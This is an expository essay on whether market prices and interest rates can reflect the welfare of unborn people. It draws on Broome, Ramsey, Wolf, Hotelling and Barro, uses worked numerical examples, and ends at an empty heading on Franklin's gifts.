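# Why market prices and interest rates cannot register the welfare of unborn people

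## How prices and interest rates reflect the people who trade

Market prices result from offers to buy and sell, which only living people can make. The same is true of interest rates, which set the terms on which people give up goods now to have goods later. Yet governments use interest rates, or similar rates, to decide how much to spend today on things that will matter for centuries, such as nuclear waste stores or limits on greenhouse gases. Unborn people, or future generations (those who do not exist yet but will or may exist later), have no part in setting those rates. Some economists and philosophers conclude that market figures cannot reflect unborn people's welfare. Others answer that owners and parents already act for them, that a government should consider only the living, or that the market rate is still the right test for public projects.

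### The price today of goods next year

The philosopher John Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, explains interest rates using wine. Suppose a bottle costs $5 now and will cost $5.25 in a year, and a bank pays 10% interest. Someone with $100 can buy twenty bottles now, or save the money and buy about twenty-one next year with the resulting $110. A bottle for next year therefore costs about $4.75 today, 25 cents less than a bottle for tonight. Broome calls this 5% difference wine's own interest rate. It is lower than the bank's 10% because the rise in the price of wine offsets half of the bank's interest. The market interest rate, after inflation, is an average of such rates over the goods people buy. It is the yearly return at which living savers and borrowers trade goods now for goods later.

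Interest compounds, so the gap between present and future values widens over time. The economist Timothy Brennan, writing in the magazine Resources in 1995, calculated that $100 at 6% grows to almost $34,000 in a century. At that rate, a reliable promise of $34,000 a hundred years from now is worth about $100 today. A forest or a company share gives its owner claims on goods at many dates, so its price depends heavily on the interest rate.

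In Broome's account, people come to value next year's bottle of wine less than tonight's because it is cheaper. Suppose next year's bottle costs 5% less, and a buyer would enjoy either bottle equally. She saves money to buy more wine next year. That leaves her with less wine this year, so each bottle of it matters more to her, while additional bottles next year matter less. She stops shifting her spending when one more bottle next year is worth 5% less to her than one more tonight, because shifting more would not help her. A neighbour who hates waiting starts with different preferences but stops at the same trade-off, because both face the same price. This reasoning does not cover people who neither buy nor sell a good, for whom the price is only an upper limit on what the good is worth.

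### The saver's condition and the Ramsey rule

Economists write the stopping point as an equation:

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × b × u′(c₁)

Here c₀ and c₁ are a person's consumption this year and next, in dollars after inflation. The well-being from consumption c is u(c), and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption. The market interest rate is r, and b is the weight the person puts on next year's well-being relative to this year's. Equal weight means b = 1, and a lower b means pure time preference, which is counting well-being for less only because it comes later. The left side of the equation is what a saver loses by giving up a dollar today, and the right side is what she gains from the 1 + r dollars it turns into. If the right side is larger, she does better by saving more, and the extra saving closes the gap. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey derived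 the same kind of condition for a whole nation in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

Suppose u′(c) = 1/c, so that an extra dollar does half as much good to someone who spends twice as much, and r is 5%. Two people each have $41,000 to live on for two years. The first is patient, with b = 1. She spends $20,500 now and banks the other $20,500, which becomes $21,525. The condition holds, since 1/20,500 equals 1.05/21,525. The second is impatient, with b = 1/1.05, or about 0.95. He spends $21,000 now and banks $20,000, which becomes $21,000. At the margin, each would need at least $1.05 next year to give up a dollar today, so an observer who saw only the interest rate could not tell which one is more patient.

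Over many years the condition becomes the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + η × g

The yearly rate of pure time preference is δ (so b = 1/(1 + δ)), and g is the yearly growth of consumption. A 1% rise in consumption lowers u′ by η (eta) per cent, so η measures how fast extra goods lose their value as people get richer. Both savers have η = 1, so the rule gives 5% = 0 + 1 × 5% for the patient saver and 5% = 5% + 1 × 0 for the impatient one.

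In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put pure time preference at 0.5%, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%, which gives a discount rate of 2.375%. They then subtracted half a percentage point because the prospect of rare economic disasters makes people save as a precaution. The result, 1.875%, roughly matched yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which ranged from 1.7% to 2.2% in June 2026. They settled on 2% for riskless benefits and added one percentage point for the risk of an ordinary project. The government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

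Freeman and Groom warn against taking the rule too literally, since it comes from a very simple model and nobody can measure δ or η well. The rule also has two uses that are easy to confuse. Economists can use it to describe how a market's interest rate relates to the tastes and prospects of the savers in that market. They can also use it to recommend the rate a government should use if its goal is to maximize total well-being, in which case δ and η are ethical choices. The British figures come from this second use, with the bond market as a check.

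### Trees, machines and patience

The interest rate depends on technology as well as on savers. Broome gives the example of a forest owner who can fell her trees now or wait a year and have 5% more timber. If next year's timber were only 2% cheaper than this year's, she and every other owner would wait, and the shortage would raise this year's price until the gap was 5%. If the gap were 8%, they would all fell now, and the extra timber would lower this year's price until the gap fell to 5%. The same holds for an economy that can turn some of this year's output into machines and get more output next year. Broome calls such a technology fertile, and he thinks fertility largely determines the interest rate, with thrift making only a small difference. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, whom he is answering, give savers a larger role.

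In Ramsey's analysis, the return on capital and people's patience both affect the interest rate, but on different time scales. At any moment, past saving determines the stock of capital, and the return on one more unit of capital sets the interest rate. Patience determines how fast the stock grows. As it grows, the return on additional capital falls. If everyone discounts future well-being at the same rate, the stock stops growing when the interest rate has fallen to that rate, which Ramsey thought might take centuries. Until then, the interest rate can be far higher than the rate at which people discount well-being, so an interest rate of 5% is not evidence that anyone cares 5% less about their well-being next year.

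He also analyzed a society in which nobody cares about their heirs. Each person starts work with nothing, saves while young, buys an annuity and dies with nothing. There is still a definite supply of capital, because at any date some people are in the saving part of their lives, and the interest rate settles at a definite level. The rate can therefore be steady and moderate even if nobody cares at all about their descendants.

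The discussion so far assumes that the return on investment equals the rate at which savers trade present for future consumption. As Robinson (1990) points out in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, this requires competition, no uncertainty and no taxes. If an investment yields 6% and the state takes a third of the yield, savers trade at 4%, which leaves two market rates to choose between.

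### Discounting goods and discounting well-being

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a later cost or benefit counts for less than an equal one today. Broome thinks much of the disagreement over discounting is a misunderstanding about what is being discounted. Economists mostly discount goods, while the philosophers who criticize them are thinking of discounting well-being. The patient saver above discounts goods at 5% a year but does not discount well-being. A dollar counts for less next year because she will be better off then and it will do her less good.

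The defence holds only in cases like hers. The impatient saver consumes the same in both years, so an extra dollar would do him as much good in either. His 5% is entirely pure time preference, which Broome calls imprudence, and reflects no difference in benefit. Broome argues that in an economy that does not grow, impatience is the only plausible way for people to adjust to a positive interest rate, and that the rate then gives no good reason to discount goods in public decisions, unless later well-being itself ought to count for less. Interest rates also differ between goods. Nobody can turn a stretch of beautiful countryside into a larger stretch next year, so its own interest rate is about zero, and an analyst who takes prices seriously should not discount it.

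Ramsey objected to any discounting of well-being, calling it "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to "weakness of the imagination". He treated the discounting of money separately. Anyone who can borrow and lend at rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, whatever weight he gives to later enjoyment. Henry Sidgwick had earlier held that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, though he allowed for the chance that later people never exist. Roy Harrod later called pure time preference a "polite expression for rapacity". By Brennan's figures, discounting well-being at 3% a year makes one unit now count for as much as nineteen a century later.

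Ramsey was less strict about discounting elsewhere. The second half of his paper works out the discounted case, and in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, he had spoken as someone who discounts the future. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), Dasgupta accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing a personal rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

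The main argument against Ramsey is that his principle would require people alive now to sacrifice too much. By his own illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Partha Dasgupta makes the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), using a simple growing economy in which capital returns r = 5% and the best share of output to save is (r − δ)/(η × r). William Nordhaus's 1994 work on climate change and Nicholas Stern's 2007 review both set η at 1. Nordhaus's δ of 3% gives a share of 40%, while Stern's δ of 0.1% gives 98%. Dasgupta agrees with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who thought it foolish to settle on a δ near zero before examining its consequences.

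The 98% depends as much on η as on δ, though. If δ is zero, the share is 1/η, which is two thirds when η is 1.5 and one third when η is 3. By raising η, someone who finds the sacrifice excessive can give more weight to the fact that later people will be richer, without counting anyone's well-being for less. Robinson reports that John Rawls and Parfit thought it a mistake to introduce time preference merely to make a theory less demanding. Parfit argued that anyone who believes no generation owes more than a certain sacrifice should appeal to that belief instead.

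Koopmans and Peter Diamond raised a different difficulty, which arises if the future is endless. No numerical measure of infinitely long histories can treat all generations alike, always rise when one generation gains and none loses, and give similar values to similar histories. A plain sum of well-being does all three over any finite period, so the result matters less to someone who expects history to end.

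The disagreement still matters in practice. The research centre CETEx urged the British reviewers, Freeman and Groom, to set pure time preference to zero. They kept it at 0.5%, but asked that the undiscounted net benefits of projects spanning generations also be shown for each date.

### What trade achieves when everyone takes part

Markets are complete when people can buy and sell today, at a known price, every good for delivery at every date and in every possible circumstance, such as wine next year or umbrellas in 2060 if it rains. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave the modern proofs of the first welfare theorem in 1951. According to the theorem, if markets are complete, all traders take prices as given, and everyone would always like a little more of something, then after trade no Pareto improvement is left, meaning no change that would make someone better off and no one worse off.

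To prove this, suppose some other use of the economy's resources made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, so together the new baskets cost more than the old. But firms already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so no rearrangement could supply the new baskets. This argument works only if everyone whose welfare is at stake is counted as a buyer and the total cost is finite. The total may not be finite when generations follow one another for ever.

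The theorem does not address fairness, since an outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can pass the test. Prices also don't measure one person's gain against another's loss. Broome imagines labour at $10 an hour, wine at $5 a bottle, and a project that makes more than two bottles from each hour of work. If the workers get the wine, they all gain. If someone forces them to work unpaid and gives the wine to others, the prices are the same, and they don't show whether the drinkers gain more than the workers lose.

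Here, a price registers someone's welfare if it would change when that person's gains or losses changed. Suppose Ann and Ben each own 50 units of food this year and 50 next year, the food does not keep, and both have the tastes of the patient saver. A unit next year then costs one unit now. Ann learns that she will be ill next year and that food will then do her twice as much good. She offers food now for food later, which raises the price of next year's food to 1.4 units of this year's. At that price, she trades 10 units of this year's food for about 7 of next year's. If she had owned two thirds of all the food, the same illness would have raised the price to nearly 1.6. Her willingness to pay, the most she would give up to obtain something, depends on her wealth as well as her need.

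The effect on price is smaller when goods grow if left unused. If Ann could leave trees standing at 5% growth, her illness would change the number of trees left but might hardly move the interest rate. If the illness struck Cleo instead, who owns nothing and cannot borrow, she would place no order. The price of next year's food would stay the same, and no owner would leave a tree standing for her except out of kindness. Unborn people cannot place orders either, whatever they will one day own.

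## The case that unborn people are missing from the market

The argument that market figures cannot reflect unborn people's welfare has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's prices and interest rates depend on the offers people make to buy, sell, borrow and lend, and on what technology and the law allow.
2. Only living people make offers.
3. The welfare of unborn people can therefore change today's prices only by changing what living people offer, either because they care about it or because they expect to gain or lose by it themselves.
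4. Living people care less about the welfare of people born long after them than those people will care about it themselves, and they expect to gain or lose little by it.
5. A figure that leaves out most of what an action does to some of the people it affects does not measure how good the action is overall.
6. So market prices and interest rates do not measure how good an action is overall when much of its effect falls on unborn people.

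The first two premises are hard to deny, and the third follows from them. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, a claim about what living people are like. Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, grants that many adults care about their children and grandchildren, and that market interest rates reflect this concern. He assumes, without offering a measurement, that this concern falls short, because a typical person values a benefit to herself more than an equal benefit to someone else. The fifth premise is about which action has the best results, so someone can accept it and still think a government should follow its voters.

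### Trading, insuring, spending and contracting

People born in 150 years cannot trade with anyone alive today. If they could, those who wanted standing forests or full aquifers would bid for them now, and an owner could be paid to leave her trees standing. Their bids would raise the present price of later goods and so lower interest rates. Broome points out that the market does not even supply interest rates for very distant dates. He also doubts that the expectations of someone saving for fifty years ahead are a sound guide. If climate change made the economy start shrinking in a few decades, a negative discount rate might be right from then on, but he does not think today's savers have allowed for that.

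Insurance is also a trade, in which one person pays another to share a risk. Rangel and Zeckhauser (2001), in *Can Market and Voting Institutions Generate Optimal Intergenerational Risk Sharing?*, give the example of an economy whose whole output goes at random either to the young or to the old. Everyone would gain from an agreement that whoever has the output shares it. But by the time the young are born, everyone knows who has the output, and those who have it no longer want the agreement. The old could have bought insurance earlier only from people their own age, who faced the same risk. According to Bohn (2005), in *Who Bears What Risk?*, insurance companies do not solve this because the savers who need the protection also own the insurers.

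In *Intergenerational Risk Sharing in the Spirit of Arrow, Debreu, and Rawls*, Ball and Mankiw (2007) worked out what the insurance would cost if the unborn could sell it. They imagined all generations meeting before history begins and trading in complete markets. Each generation knows when it will live but not how well its investments will do. In the simplest version of the model, people save when young and spend when old, and only one generation faces an uncertain return.

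Suppose that savings of 100 normally grow to 200 by old age, but that one generation's savings will grow to either 250 or 150, with equal probability. Without the meeting, this generation bears the whole risk. If the meeting takes place, then under their equations the exposed generation ends up with 221 after a good return and 172 after a bad one, and every later generation gets 229 or 178 instead of a certain 200. After a bad return, each young generation gives 22 of its 100 to the old and receives 22 from the next generation in old age. After a good return, each old generation passes about 29 to the young. Later generations accept the risk because they end up with about 203 on average.

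People would sell the insurance if one unit of goods after a bad return traded for about 1.29 units after a good one. Nobody can observe this price in today's markets, because most of those people do not exist yet.

Spending affects what producers make and invent. Suppose a drug company is choosing between a treatment for ten thousand patients today and one for a disease that will strike ten million people in 150 years. Only the first drug has customers. A patent on the second would expire more than a century before the first sale, so the company would earn nothing from it unless someone alive today paid for it through charity or taxes. Without expected revenue, the company has no market signal that the second drug is worth developing.

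A contract can make someone's pay depend on the later effects of what they do. Residents near a factory can pay its owner to fit a filter, or have the owner promise compensation if the filter fails. Either way, polluting costs the owner money. Smetters's *Trading with the Unborn* describes a "biological trading constraint" that prevents the living from negotiating such contracts with people who do not exist yet. Two living people can sign a contract to benefit someone unborn, but they choose the terms and can usually agree to change them.

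### A leak in year 150

Two versions of the world could have the same technology and laws, and living people with the same preferences, property and beliefs, but differ in how people born in 150 years will fare. Those people will live long and well in one version and be sick and poor in the other. Every living person has the same reasons to buy and sell in both versions, so they make the same offers, and every price is the same.

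As it stands, however, this test is too strict, because a living person can fail it. If Ann is going to be ill next year and nobody suspects it, including Ann, the price of next year's food does not change either, because prices can only reflect what people believe. But once Ann learns that she will be ill, she places a different order, even if nobody else cares about her. The unborn victims of an epidemic in 150 years cannot hear about it today and change their orders, so the news changes prices only to the extent that the people who do hear it care about the victims or expect to lose money themselves.

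Suppose a company is choosing between two storage sites for nuclear waste. The cheaper one saves $100 million now but will leak in 150 years. By then the company will have closed, and the law gives victims no claim on anyone's heirs. No one alive today expects the leak to cost them anything, and the company's owners do not care what happens after their deaths. The cheaper site is therefore better for the company by $100 million, whether the leak will harm ten people or ten million.

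Suppose that each victim could claim $1 million in year 150, and that the company had to set aside enough money today to pay the claims. At an interest rate of 2%, each dollar set aside would grow to about $19.50, and the company would choose the sound store if it expected more than about 1,950 victims. At 5%, it would do so only if it expected more than about 151,000.

The interest rate therefore matters a great deal once someone can make the company pay for the leak. Otherwise the company has no later cost to discount, and even an interest rate of zero would not change its choice. A government analyst can include the victims in her own calculation, but she cannot learn from the market how many there will be or what they would have paid to avoid the leak.

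### Broome's trust for future generations

In *Discounting the Future*, Broome calls the people missing from the market "disenfranchised generations". They are most of the people affected by some projects. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and he expects the main benefits of controlling global warming to come more than a century from now. To show what would change if future generations were represented, he imagines a trust that can borrow against their future earnings and buy resources for them to use.

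He then raises the objection that the trust would hardly affect interest rates once the economy had settled down, since technology largely determines them in his account. If so, market rates would already be about right, and it would not matter that future generations had no part in setting them.

Broome answers that much would change before the economy settled. Suppose a forest holds 1,000 tonnes of timber and grows 5% a year, and its owners are about to fell 400 tonnes. The trust outbids the sawmills for 200 of those tonnes and leaves the trees standing. While it is buying, the price of later timber rises, so next year's timber is less than 5% cheaper than this year's. Once it stops, the owners' choice between felling and waiting brings the gap back to 5%. The interest rate is the same as before, but 800 tonnes are standing instead of 600. Broome concludes that living people have their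 present share of the world's resources only because future generations cannot bid for them. He thinks a government that took account of those generations would use a lower interest rate than the market's.

Broome's book of two years earlier gives a somewhat different account of the final interest rate. When a government invests on a large scale, and so transfers resources to later people, the return on further investment falls, and the economy may settle at a lower interest rate than before. This is closer to Ramsey's analysis, in which the return falls as capital accumulates. Broome's main point does not depend on which account is right, because resources move forward in time on both.

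But the trust has to pay for what it buys. If it borrows $100 at 2%, it will owe about $1,950 in year 150. The first lenders will have died long before then, so the trust must repay each set of lenders with money from the next. The forest's owners will have received the full price for their trees. How much wealth living people would really give up depends on how much future people will own and how much of it the trust can pledge, and Broome does not say how much that is.

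Governments can already borrow on behalf of people who are not yet born. Bohn explains that the power to tax lets governments commit future taxpayers, and that they tend to refinance public debt repeatedly, which passes it on to later generations. Similarly, if a government promises retirees a fixed pension whatever happens to the economy, younger and unborn taxpayers bear more than their share of the risk. The economist A. C. Pigou thought of the state as a trustee for unborn generations. A trustee would have to spend the borrowed money for their benefit, but Bohn warns that governments may instead shift risks onto them to please current voters.

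Rangel and Zeckhauser found the same danger in a model of voting. Old voters always favour a heavy tax on the young, because they will not live to see the next vote. Young voters may support fair sharing of risks if they expect their successors to treat them the same way. But it is always possible that each generation will instead take as much from the other as its votes and the constitution allow, which leaves everyone worse off than if no transfers were possible. People in the model live for only two periods, and the economists expect cooperation to be easier when generations overlap for longer.

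A more limited version of the trust would only share risks. Smetters asks what trades a representative of the unborn would negotiate today, and shows that a government could reproduce those trades for one class of securities with a tax on investment income. The state would take a share of investors' gains and bear the same share of their losses, so later taxpayers would share the risk much as if they had bought part of the investment.

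### Adam and Eve's ninety years

Clark Wolf's *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations* (1996) describes an economy that works well for the only two people in it, Adam and Eve. Each owns fields that produce manna to eat and forests that produce wood to burn. Adam has more wood than he needs and too little manna, and Eve has the opposite. Every year they trade until no Pareto improvement is left. Neither wood nor manna keeps until the following year.

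Adam and Eve can use their land gently and have the same harvest forever, or work it harder and have larger harvests for ninety years, after which it soon produces almost nothing. Their trade is efficient every year in either case. Prices may not reflect the decline, because if the harvests of wood and manna shrink together, the price of wood in manna can stay the same.

Wolf says Adam and Eve might choose gentle use if they expect to live long enough to suffer the consequences themselves and do not discount the future heavily. Both conditions matter. Suppose gentle use yields 100 units a year, and hard use yields 120 for ninety years and then nothing. If Adam has fifty years to live, hard use gives him 20 extra units every year, and he dies before the harvests stop. An immortal Adam would still choose hard use if he discounted later harvests at more than about 2% a year.

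Caring about their children might not change the decision. A daughter born this year could enjoy the larger harvests for her whole life, while a great-grandchild born in year 60 would have thirty good years and then famine. If people care most about the descendants they will meet, as Wolf thinks likely, their love for their children may even give them a reason to wear out the land.

The example shows that a market can be efficient every year while the economy heads for ruin. Efficiency within a year concerns only how people divide that year's goods, so it cannot show whether one series of harvests is better than another. Wolf notes that some economists use a broader standard that counts gains and losses at every date, but says the usual theorems do not show that markets meet it. The first welfare theorem does cover goods at different dates, but it does not apply here because Eden's later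 inhabitants are not buyers.

The example does not show that wearing out the land is inefficient by the broader standard. With the figures above, everyone who dies before the land fails would lose 20 units a year from a switch to gentle use. Later people would gain far more, but they cannot send manna back as compensation, so the switch is not a Pareto improvement. Wolf's objection is about justice. He holds that people who can meet their own needs and still leave later generations able to meet theirs should do so. In Ball and Mankiw's model, by contrast, every generation would gain from the insurance, as judged before anyone knows how the investment will turn out.

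Wolf does not conclude that societies should give up markets. He thinks environmental laws have a better record of conserving resources than free markets do, but that political control might do no better. He also replies to economists who expect mine owners or inventors to prevent shortages. His Eden example leaves out the option to sell, which most landowners have. A buyer would pay less for land with ten good years left than for land with ninety, so Adam and Eve would have a selfish reason to look after the soil if they could sell it.

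## The case that owners and heirs already speak for them

Opponents of the argument accept that unborn people make no offers. Most reject the fourth premise, that living people care too little about later people and have too little at stake in their welfare. An owner can sell to a buyer who will sell to another, so what users in the distant future will pay affects her wealth today. Parents care about children who will care about children of their own. Donors can leave money in trust for people they will never meet.

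### A farm that changes hands

Capitalisation means that an asset's price today includes everything buyers expect later buyers to pay for it. Suppose a farmer owns land that earns $10,000 a year for ever if she farms it gently. At an interest rate of 5% the land is worth $200,000, since that sum in the bank would also earn $10,000 a year. She could instead farm it hard and earn $10,500 a year for fifty years, after which the soil would be useless. She expects to die in forty years and does not care what happens after that.

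A landowner plans to sell in year 20 to a buyer who will sell in year 40. Anyone buying in year 40 would pay $200,000 for sound land, but only about $81,100 for land with ten good years left. The buyer in year 20 expects the lower resale price for such land, and so offers less too.

| Date of sale | Price of land farmed gently | Price of land farmed hard |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $200,000 | $191,700 |
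| Year 20 | $200,000 | $161,400 |
| Year 40 | $200,000 | $81,100 |
| Year 50 | $200,000 | $0 |

Hard farming brings the farmer an extra $500 a year for twenty years, which is worth about $6,200 today. It also costs her $38,600 when she sells, which is worth about $14,500 today, so she is about $8,300 better off farming gently. The buyer in year 40 may not have been born yet, and no owner in the chain cares about anyone who comes later. Each owner only has to expect the next buyer to inspect the soil.

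Stroup and Goodman (1992), in *Property Rights, Environmental Resources, and the Future*, argue that an owner's wealth falls as soon as an appraiser or possible buyer foresees trouble, however distant. They apply the same reasoning to companies. A manager who will leave in three years may want quick profits, but shareholders who see the later damage coming will pay less for the shares now.

Resale gives a mortal owner the same reason to conserve as an immortal one who discounts at the market interest rate, but that reason may not be enough to protect the land. In the Eden example, gentle use yields 100 units a year for ever, while hard use yields 120 a year for ninety years. At an interest rate of 5%, gently used land would sell for 2,000 units and hard-used land for about 2,370, so Adam and Eve would wear out the soil even if they could sell the land. At 1%, the prices would be 10,000 and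 about 7,100, and they would look after it. Today's price does reflect what later buyers will pay, but discounted at a rate those buyers had no part in setting.

### Speculators and owners

In *Property Rights and Natural Resource Management* (1979), the economists Stroup and Baden argue that private ownership saves more for later generations than a democratic vote would. They imagine a copper mine that can be dug now or later. Suppose digging now is worth $10 million, and five people put the present value of waiting at $6 million, $7 million, $8 million, $9 million and $12 million. They would vote four to one to dig now, even if everyone voted for what they thought was best for society. In an auction, the fifth person would buy the mine for a little over $10 million and leave the copper in the ground.

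She is a speculator, and she need not live to see the copper used, because she can sell the mine to another speculator. Stroup and Baden call her the future's "representative" in the market. Robert Solow said in a 1973 lecture that the future brings no endowment of its own to today's markets. Stroup and Baden reply that its endowment is what speculators expect future buyers to pay, so today's price reflects bidders "yet unborn".

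The auction saves the copper because the most optimistic bidder wins, and she may be wrong. Stroup and Baden accept that if she is, both she and the people who went without copper lose. They add that a futures market would weaken the effect, because people who expect the price to fall could then bet against it. The extra saving in their model therefore comes from optimists having more influence than pessimists. A speculator has no reason to save copper for people who will need it badly but have little money to pay for it.

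In *Free Market Versus Political Environmentalism* (1992), Terry Anderson and Donald Leal, who helped develop free market environmentalism, give examples of what happens when a resource gains owners. In the open sea, a fisherman who leaves a fish to breed usually leaves it for someone else to catch. A transferable quota gives him a share of the total catch that he can keep or sell. They report that the value of quotas in Australia's bluefin tuna fishery doubled within six months of their introduction, while the fleet's capacity fell by 60%. In a New Zealand abalone fishery, quotas rose nearly sixfold in value in two years, and the fishermen paid for a breeding programme that helped the abalone recover.

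The abalone programme is what we would expect from capitalisation, since the fishermen spent money on catches they could sell or use later. The rise in the value of tuna quotas is weaker evidence, because six months is a short time and a smaller fleet with lower costs would have made quotas more valuable even to buyers who looked only a few years ahead.

Fred Smith, founder of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes a similar case with birds in the think tank's *Sustainable Development*. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons and no chickens. Nobody owned the pigeons, which are now extinct, while chickens had owners who guarded and bred them and now number in the billions. Smith also describes how the French fur trade threatened Canada's beavers until Native American communities divided the land into territories and managed the beavers in each. Beaver numbers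 then held steady for about a century, until English settlers ignored the boundaries.

These writers mostly compare owners with governments, which they think do worse. Stroup and Goodman argue that an official gains nothing personally by making public land more valuable, and that a politician answers only to current voters. Their evidence comes from bus services, pensions and the regulation of electricity prices. Plantico (1992), in *A Property Rights Strategy for Protecting the Environment*, is sympathetic but replies that these cases show only that governments favour the short run, not that private owners take a long view of natural resources. He suggests comparing private and public forests or oyster beds instead. Comparing the prices of leases of different lengths would test more directly how far ahead buyers look.

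Some laws also stop people from leaving resources unused until later. The law professor Huffman, in *Protecting the Environment from Orthodox Environmentalism*, cites the Homestead Act of 1862, which required settlers to occupy their land for five years before they could own it, and western American water law, under which people lose rights to water they do not use. He argues that many such laws rested on a mistaken belief that speculation hinders the development of resources. In his view, mainstream environmentalists fail to see that speculators help later generations by holding resources back.

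### Hotelling's rule for resources that run out

Copper ore does not grow back like a crop, so an owner can sell each tonne only once. Harold Hotelling's *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931) gives the standard account of when she will sell. Suppose a tonne brings $100 after the cost of digging it out, and the bank pays 5%. If she sells now, she will have $105 next year, so she gains by waiting only if she expects the ore to bring more than that. As with Broome's forest owners, who choose between felling and waiting, the mine owners' choices move prices until a tonne brings 5% more next year than it does this year.

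Hotelling's rule is therefore that the price of a resource, after the cost of extraction, rises at the rate of interest:

pₜ = p₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p₀ is the net price today, pₜ is the net price in t years, and r is the interest rate. Suppose owners have 100 tonnes to sell over two years and digging costs nothing. Each year, the price is $200 minus $1 for every tonne sold that year. The owners will sell about 54 tonnes this year at $146 and 46 next year at $154. They leave nearly half the ore for next year's buyers without caring about those people. A monopolist would usually sell even more slowly to keep the price up, so some economists worry that owners save too much.

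Wolf replies that a high price shows how much people can pay, which may differ from how much they need. Suppose next year's buyers need the ore just as much but can pay only half as much. Then even the first tonne would sell for only $100 next year. The owners can sell all 100 tonnes for $100 each this year, so they do, and next year's buyers get nothing. As Wolf points out, owners conserve in Hotelling's model because they expect the economy to stay prosperous as the resource runs down. If they expect shortages to make later people poor, they have a reason to sell early, which makes the shortages worse.

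He also doubts that real owners behave as the model assumes. People care less about income that arrives after their death, managers need quick results to keep their jobs, and a firm in debt may need cash now. The resale chain resolves much of this problem, because an owner who cannot wait can sell the whole mine to someone who can. The problem remains where sales are costly or forbidden, or where an owner fears that the state will take the mine before she can sell it.

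The price record does not fit the simple rule well. Stroup and Goodman acknowledge that most resource prices have stayed level or fallen over long periods. They infer that markets have saved too much for later generations, who were richer anyway. This follows only if owners could have foreseen the fall in prices. If new deposits and cheaper mining surprised them, they may have saved a sensible amount given what they knew. Either way, the record gives little reason to think that owners depleted minerals too fast.

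### Scarcity and substitutes

No price can rise at 5% a year forever, because buyers eventually turn to something else. If a substitute for copper costs ten times as much as copper does now, a copper price rising at 5% a year will reach that level in about 47 years. The prospect of replacing copper gives inventors a reason to look for a cheaper substitute.

The economist Julian Simon built a more optimistic argument on this in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He proposed defining copper by its uses, such as carrying electricity or messages, instead of by its chemistry. On that definition, the supply grows whenever someone finds another way to do the same job. Simon thought human ingenuity had no fixed limit, so he concluded that the supply of resources had none either. Fred Smith gives the example of communication cables, in which glass fibres made from sand have replaced tons of copper wire.

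Wolf agrees that scarcity encourages invention but thinks Simon claims too much for it. Inventors earn more by serving people who can pay, so a poor generation may badly need a substitute and still attract little research. A larger reward makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Nobody can be sure that any amount of spending would produce cheap fusion power, and a substitute for clean air is harder to imagine than one for copper. New technology can also create new problems, as the car did when it replaced the horse and filled cities with smog.

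Simon's argument has the advantage over Hotelling's that it does not require anyone alive today to look far ahead, because people can respond when a shortage raises the price. That works for a metal that becomes scarce gradually over decades, but not for damage that people cannot undo or a need so urgent that the research would take too long.

### Families that behave as if they lived for ever

Dynastic altruism means caring about one's children's welfare, which includes their care for their own children, and so on down the line. Robert Barro worked out its consequences in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974). In a simple version, a parent's welfare V₀ is the well-being from her own consumption plus a fraction a of her child's welfare:

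V₀ = u(c₀) + a × V₁

The child's welfare V₁ has the same form, as does the grandchild's, so substituting each into the one before gives:

V₀ = u(c₀) + a × u(c₁) + a² × u(c₂) + a³ × u(c₃) + …

The parent cares directly only about her child, yet every later generation appears in the sum. She plans like one person who will live for ever and discounts future well-being. If a is 0.8 and generations are thirty years apart, the discount is about 0.75% a year, and someone born in 150 years counts for about a third as much as the parent. If a is 0.5, the discount is about 2.3% a year, and that person counts for 3% as much.

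Barro asked whether government debt makes people feel richer. Suppose the state borrows $1,000 at 2%, gives it to a parent, and plans to tax her child $1,811 in thirty years to repay the loan. A parent who planned to leave a bequest anyway has no reason to spend the gift. She saves it and leaves $1,811 more, which pays the tax. Everyone consumes as much as they would have without the loan, and the interest rate does not change.

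If all families were like this, people born in 150 years would have ancestors saving on their behalf, and the market interest rate would reflect that saving. But this requires every generation in between to want to leave money to the next. A parent who would like to take money from her richer child cannot leave a negative bequest, so when the state gives her $1,000 at the child's expense, she spends it. People without children have no descendants to save for. Even families that save for every later generation do so only for their own descendants. When a company chooses where to store nuclear waste, a parent has little reason to pay for the safer site if the victims will probably belong to other families.

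B. Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell raised a deeper problem in *Is Everything Neutral?* (1988). Barro treats each family as a separate line, but most children's parents come from different families. Suppose Ann's daughter marries Ben's son, and both Ann and Ben give money to the couple. If the state takes $1,000 from Ann and gives it to Ben, she gives the couple $1,000 less and he gives them $1,000 more, so everyone has as much to spend as before. If Ben's other child marries into a third family, that family is linked to Ann's too. After enough marriages, almost everyone belongs to one network of givers.

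If Barro's assumptions held throughout such a network, transferring money between any two members would change nothing. Taxes on work would not discourage it, because a worker would value her own income no more than that of the strangers who receive the revenue. Prices would no longer guide anyone's choices. Bernheim and Bagwell considered these results plainly false and concluded that at least one of the assumptions must be false.

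Parents may love their children and leave them money, but the model requires their concern to pass undiminished through an unbroken chain of gifts, and it cannot. Because families intermarry, a victim of a leak in 150 years, five generations from now, could have up to 32 ancestors in today's generation, but each of them can leave the saving to the others. And if they were all as closely linked as the model implies, taxes and prices would have stopped mattering long ago.

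### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

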